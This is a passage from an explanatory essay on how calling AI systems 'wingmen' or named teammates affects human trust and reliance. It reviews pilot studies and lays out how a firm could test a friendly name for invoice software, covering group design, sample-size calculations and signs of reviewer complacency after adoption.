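A lead also has some trust in a new human wingman before they fly together. The title means that instructors have trained and tested her, so the lead can reasonably expect a basic level of skill. Calling a drone a wingman encourages the same expectation without the same basis, unless the air force requires the drone to pass comparable tests.

Jensen's unit seems to be working towards something like that. He said the unit treats the mission software much like a student pilot, first making sure it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then adding harder tasks as confidence grows. "Student pilot" may be a better description for now, because it encourages supervision and suggests that the aircraft is ready for some jobs but not others.

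The effect of a name on trust should shrink as a pilot gains experience. One way to model this is to treat her starting belief as if it came from flights she had already seen. Suppose that a pilot who hears a neutral name starts as if she had seen one success and one failure, while a pilot who hears "wingman" starts as if she had seen 19 successes and one failure. Both then watch an aircraft that succeeds 75% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

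| Flights observed | Expected success rate, neutral name | Expected success rate, "wingman" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 73% | 85% |
| 200 | 75% | 77% |

If both pilots notice every failure, the name hardly matters after 200 flights. But if the pilot who heard "wingman" checks less often, she will miss some failures, and her overly high opinion of the aircraft could last much longer. The name also has the most influence in the first flights, when the pilot has the least evidence and a mistake might be serious.

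### What studies of pilots have measured

Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tried to measure pilots' trust during flight. In work DARPA described in 2021, University of Iowa researchers fitted a jet trainer with sensors that recorded the physical responses of a pilot in the back seat, who managed a simulated battle. A safety pilot in the front flew the aircraft by following directions from an AI system, so it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying.

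The researchers compared how often the pilot looked outside to check the AI's flying with how much time she spent on the battle. This is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire, because it records what she did when she also had a battle to manage. But fewer glances outside are a good sign only if the AI needs less checking. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to vary how well the AI flies and see whether pilots look outside more when it flies badly.

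Studies of a collision-avoidance system in the F-16 come closer to showing how pilots develop trust in a machine they actually use. The system, Auto GCAS, predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react in time, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In a 2016 case study of test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that trust depended partly on whether the system avoided unnecessary interventions and whether its manoeuvres resembled what a pilot would do. Trust also depended on training that let pilots see and verify the system's reliability.

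In 2017, Lyons and colleagues compared F-16 pilots with different amounts of flying experience. Experienced pilots and novices trusted the system about equally, but the novices reported more potential for complacency. Pilots who trust a machine equally may therefore differ in how likely they are to become careless about it. However, the study relied on self-reports, and the researchers could not randomly assign flying experience, so the groups may also differ in other ways, such as confidence in their own flying.

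Auto GCAS has a technical name and isn't presented as a colleague, so pilots evidently don't need teammate framing to trust a machine. But it does one narrow job, and pilots can easily understand what counts as success. A CCA may have to find targets, avoid other aircraft and choose its own route in the same mission, which makes a good record harder to interpret.

Panganiban, Matthews and Long came closer to testing teammate framing in a 2020 simulator experiment, in which an autonomous wingman communicated its intention to support the pilot. Such messages concern the part of trust Lyons and colleagues described when they wrote that a pilot must believe a drone will help her when needed.

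Such a message could be useful if it gave the pilot specific information, such as that the drone was about to leave its patrol to protect her. A general promise of support would be closer to framing, because its wording would be the same whether or not the drone could keep it. The experiment was about what the wingman communicated, so it can't show what effect calling the drone a "wingman" has.

None of these studies changed only the name. They measured pilots' responses to software that seemed to be flying, their trust in a collision-avoidance system, or their reactions to a wingman's messages. To measure the effect of the word "wingman", researchers would need to give pilots the same aircraft, with the same software and behaviour, under different names. The ship-defence game described earlier is a closer comparison, but it also changed the instructions on how to use the partner.

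The name may matter most to pilots who never control a drone. Jensen said that in a formation of 150 aircraft, everyone has to trust the drones to stay in their assigned airspace and keep a safe distance. Few of those pilots will have seen hundreds of virtual runs, so they will have to rely on the briefing and on what the word "wingman" leads them to expect. At Emerald Flag, briefly telling these pilots where the drones will fly, who controls the drones and what the drones will do if they lose contact would be more useful than calling them wingmen.

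## Testing a framing before adopting it

An organisation can't learn from published experiments how its own staff will react to a label. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, and about seven used a simulated AI. Suppose the firm with the invoice software is still deciding whether to introduce it as Robin, the newest member of the accounts team. It can give some of the people who will check the invoices the friendly introduction and others a plain one, then count the mistakes each group misses in the same invoices.

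### Setting up the comparison

The two introductions should differ in one element, so that the firm knows what to drop if reviewers miss more errors. Testing a name, a face and a place on the organisation chart separately takes one group for each, plus a group that gets the plain description. A firm that can run only two groups can give one all three elements and the other the plain description, but it will learn only whether to launch the three together.

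The plain description needs careful wording. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers tried to keep general trust in the AI from affecting their results. They avoided humanlike language, always called the system "the AI", and called its answers "suggestions" to make clear that they could be wrong. The word "suggestions" is a mild warning, which could lower reliance by itself. The firm's plain group should read the description the firm would actually use if it dropped the name.

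Both groups should check identical output. The firm can run the software once on some old invoices, save the results and show them to everyone. Flathmann and colleagues found that people write differently to an AI "teammate", so with a live chatbot the label could change the answers as well as how people check them.

The saved output needs errors that the firm knows about, preferably ones the software has made, because invented errors can look odd. Many airports test their screeners by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

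The ALEX-3 experiment is a good model for the rest of the procedure. Wiles and colleagues grouped managers by department, how often they reviewed work and how often they used AI, then assigned the wordings at random within each group. They also rotated the documents so that each appeared equally often in each position, which matters when people run out of time before the last one. They adjusted each manager's error score for her baseline test result, which makes the comparison more precise.

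### What else a label makes people believe

Changing one word in a description can change several of a reader's beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) found in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that telling people a country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about where it is. Similarly, calling software an "AI employee" might lead reviewers to believe that the IT department has tested it for months.

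If the firm only wants to know whether the name leads to more missed errors, it may not care which belief is responsible. But an effect that depends on a false belief could disappear once staff learn the truth. The firm can check for such beliefs by asking both groups, after the task, how long the software has been in use and who tested it. If the answers differ, the name has changed beliefs that the firm did not intend to change.

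Stating the facts in both introductions helps, but Dafoe and colleagues found that this evens out the groups' beliefs only about those facts and closely related ones. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Their own method, describing a situation in which chance decides the feature, tended to even out all the beliefs. The firm could tell everyone that it drew lots to decide whether the software would have a name. Reviewers would then have no reason to infer anything from the name, but they might also take it less seriously than they would after a real launch.

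### Behaviour first, questions afterwards

The firm also needs to know whether people noticed the name, but asking them can change what they do next. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes an experiment in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the researchers first asked them about their feelings. It also cites evidence that people who had just passed a common type of attention check answered later questions more reflectively. An attention check before the invoices could therefore make everyone more careful and hide the effect the firm is looking for.

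The firm should show people the introduction and then the invoices, collect their trust ratings, and finally ask a factual question such as "Who or what prepared these payments?" It shouldn't exclude people who answer wrongly. One wording may be easier to miss than the other, as the tool wording was in the ALEX-3 experiment, and excluding people would then leave two groups that differed in attentiveness as well as wording.

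Trust ratings shouldn't be the main result of the test. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI finished the session more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. A firm that relied only on a questionnaire might conclude that Robin had improved the work.

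### How many people to test

Suppose that reviewers accept 40% of the software's wrong answers with the plain description, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 50% with the name. If each person judges one wrong answer, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the name has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Some planners use the average of the two rates in both brackets. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, a fertility trial that also compares 40% with 50%, uses this method and gets 388.

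Few firms have 770 invoice reviewers, but each reviewer can judge several wrong answers. Ten answers from one person are worth less than ten from different people, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless throughout. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a treatment on whole clinics, and they multiply the sample by a "design effect", which *Variability in the performance of preventive services*, a plan for a study of Spanish health centres, gives as:

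design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For the firm, m is the number of wrong answers each person judges, and ICC is the correlation between answers from the same person. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The firm needs 385 × 3.7 = 1,425 answers per group, or 143 people.

| Wrong answers each person judges | People per group | Invoices each person checks if 5% are wrong |
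|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 20 |
| 5 | 170 | 100 |
| 10 | 143 | 200 |
| 20 | 129 | 400 |

Showing each person more than about ten invoices helps little, and at this correlation each group needs at least about 116 people however many invoices each person sees. The correlation is a guess until the firm has run a pilot. If it is 0.6, each group would need 247 people giving ten answers each.

Reviewers who sit together will also notice that only some of them have a tool called Robin. The firm can avoid this by giving whole teams the same introduction, but colleagues tend to work alike, so the design effect applies again. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' results, the number needed rises from 143 to 208. For small samples, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises caution with these formulas and suggests simulating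 the study on a computer instead.

A firm with 60 reviewers can still run the test, but it will probably miss a small effect. With 30 people per group and ten wrong answers each, the rise must be about 21 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even with the full sample, finding no effect wouldn't show that the name is harmless. If both groups of 143 accepted 40% of the wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way. To be reasonably sure of ruling out a rise of 5 points, the firm would need about 560 people per group.

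### Whether the name affects some users more

After a disappointing result, it is tempting to look for a group of users in which the name did have an effect. But comparing the effect in two groups (an "interaction") takes far more people than measuring the average effect. If a share f of users belongs to the group of interest, and the difference between the two groups' effects is as large as the average effect, the sample has to grow by this factor:

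1 ÷ [f × (1 − f)]

For a subgroup that makes up 23% of users, the share of managers in the ALEX-3 survey whose firms had AI agents on their charts, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.23 × 0.77), or about 5.6. The 385 people per group become about 2,170, and the 143 become about 810. The factor is large because the estimate for the smaller subgroup is imprecise, and subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors. If the two subgroups were the same size, the factor would be 4.

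Differences in an effect between groups are often smaller than the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives an example with two groups of equal size and a difference half as large as the average effect. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect that difference. If the study does find a significant difference, its estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

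However, if the name affects only the smaller group, the effect is harder to detect in the average. A 10-point rise among 23% of users is a 2.3-point rise across all users, which would take over 7,000 people per condition to detect. A firm that suspects this should specify the group before the test and recruit more people from it. If it only needs to know the effect within that group, it can test that group alone, with the original 385 or 143 people.

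Researchers often wrongly conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons underpowered studies seem to succeed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends testing the difference itself. Planners can also overestimate the power of that test. The fertility trial's planners expect roughly 860 patients to be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two patient groups in how well the treatment works. By the arithmetic above, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it, even if the groups were equal in size.

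### Imaginary work and guessed purposes

Asking staff to imagine working with Robin is quicker than giving them invoices to check, but the results contain opinions and no count of errors caught or missed. Asking people to predict what the software will answer is a similar shortcut. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes this from studying the decisions people make with the software's help.

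Even a test with real invoices is artificial. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that applying any experiment's results to the real world is "a leap of faith", and that researchers should give participants a chance to understand the task. For the firm, this means telling reviewers how bad a missed error is compared with a needless query. Otherwise, two reviewers may respond differently to the same name because one thinks speed matters most and the other thinks accuracy does.

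People may also guess what the test is about and try to help the researchers. *From Perception to Action* (2026) tested features meant to make people use chatbots more sustainably, and asked participants to rate their energy awareness every day. The paper acknowledges that the question alone may have raised awareness, and that people may have chosen the low-energy mode because they had worked out what the researchers wanted.

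A firm can make the purpose of its test harder to guess by describing it in true but broad terms, such as a study of how people review invoices. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) recruited participants with a broad description and asked them at the end what they thought the study was about. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) also collected guesses, repeated its analyses as a check and found the same general results. The firm should distrust a result that depends entirely on the participants who guessed correctly.

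Participants who guess the hypothesis may distort results less than researchers fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. But those participants weren't working for the researchers, and an employee who suspects her manager is testing how carefully she reads has a stronger reason to read carefully.

### Testing again after some weeks

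A first session shows how people respond while a framing is new. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month. Their rate of questioning it rose from 12.8% to 17.7%, then fell to 15.6%. A shorter study might have reported only that people were learning to question the AI.

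Attitudes toward AI can also change separately from dependence on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive and negative feelings about it both faded. The firm should therefore repeat the invoice test, with new errors, after a month or two of real use.

The plain group has to continue as well. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it with each session, whichever version they had. Without the plain group, the firm might credit Robin's name with an increase that came from familiarity. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) adds that measures of reliance may not show whether people are losing their own skills. Having reviewers process a few invoices without the software would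 help to show that.

### Signs of trouble after adoption

Once the software is in daily use, the easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers correct it, but a drop in corrections could mean either that the software has improved or that reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose the software at first misreads 50 of every 1,000 invoices, and reviewers correct 40 per 1,000 in the first month and 20 in the third. If the software now misreads only 25, reviewers are still catching 80% of the errors. If it still misreads 50, they are catching only 40%, and 30 wrong payments go out per 1,000 invoices instead of 10.

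To tell these apart, the firm has to measure the software's accuracy separately, for example by rechecking a random sample of its output before any reviewer sees it. Planting errors tests the reviewers more directly. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors in the first month and 8 of 20 in the third, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm also needs a way to keep any planted errors that reviewers miss out of the real payments.

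Airports already test screeners with planted threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners whose monthly results on these projected threats fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Planting errors may also improve checking. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students looking for a rare letter found it more often when the researchers added extra examples and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the extra examples, so a firm that plants only misread totals may get good scores from reviewers who still overlook changed bank details.

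Other records can help, although each sign also has innocent explanations:

| What the firm sees | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections fall while measured accuracy stays the same | Reviewers are checking less | They have stopped fixing trivial mistakes |
| Handwritten invoices no longer take longer to review than typed ones | Reviewers have stopped concentrating on the weak spots | The software now reads handwriting better |
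| Requests for a second review rise while first reviewers find fewer errors | Reviewers are leaving the checking to someone else | The invoices have become harder |
| Reviewers change more of the software's correct answers | Underreliance, perhaps after a visible failure | New staff are still learning |
| Accuracy changes after an update but the correction rate doesn't | Reviewers are relying on the software's reputation | They have seen too few results to notice |

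None of these signs shows that the name is to blame, since people can grow careless with a plainly named program too. The firm can check by keeping a few teams on the plain description and comparing them with the teams that have Robin. If corrections fall much more steeply in the Robin teams, that is a reason to drop the name. If corrections fall equally in both groups, renaming the software won't help, and the firm should look at how many invoices it expects each reviewer to check in a day.
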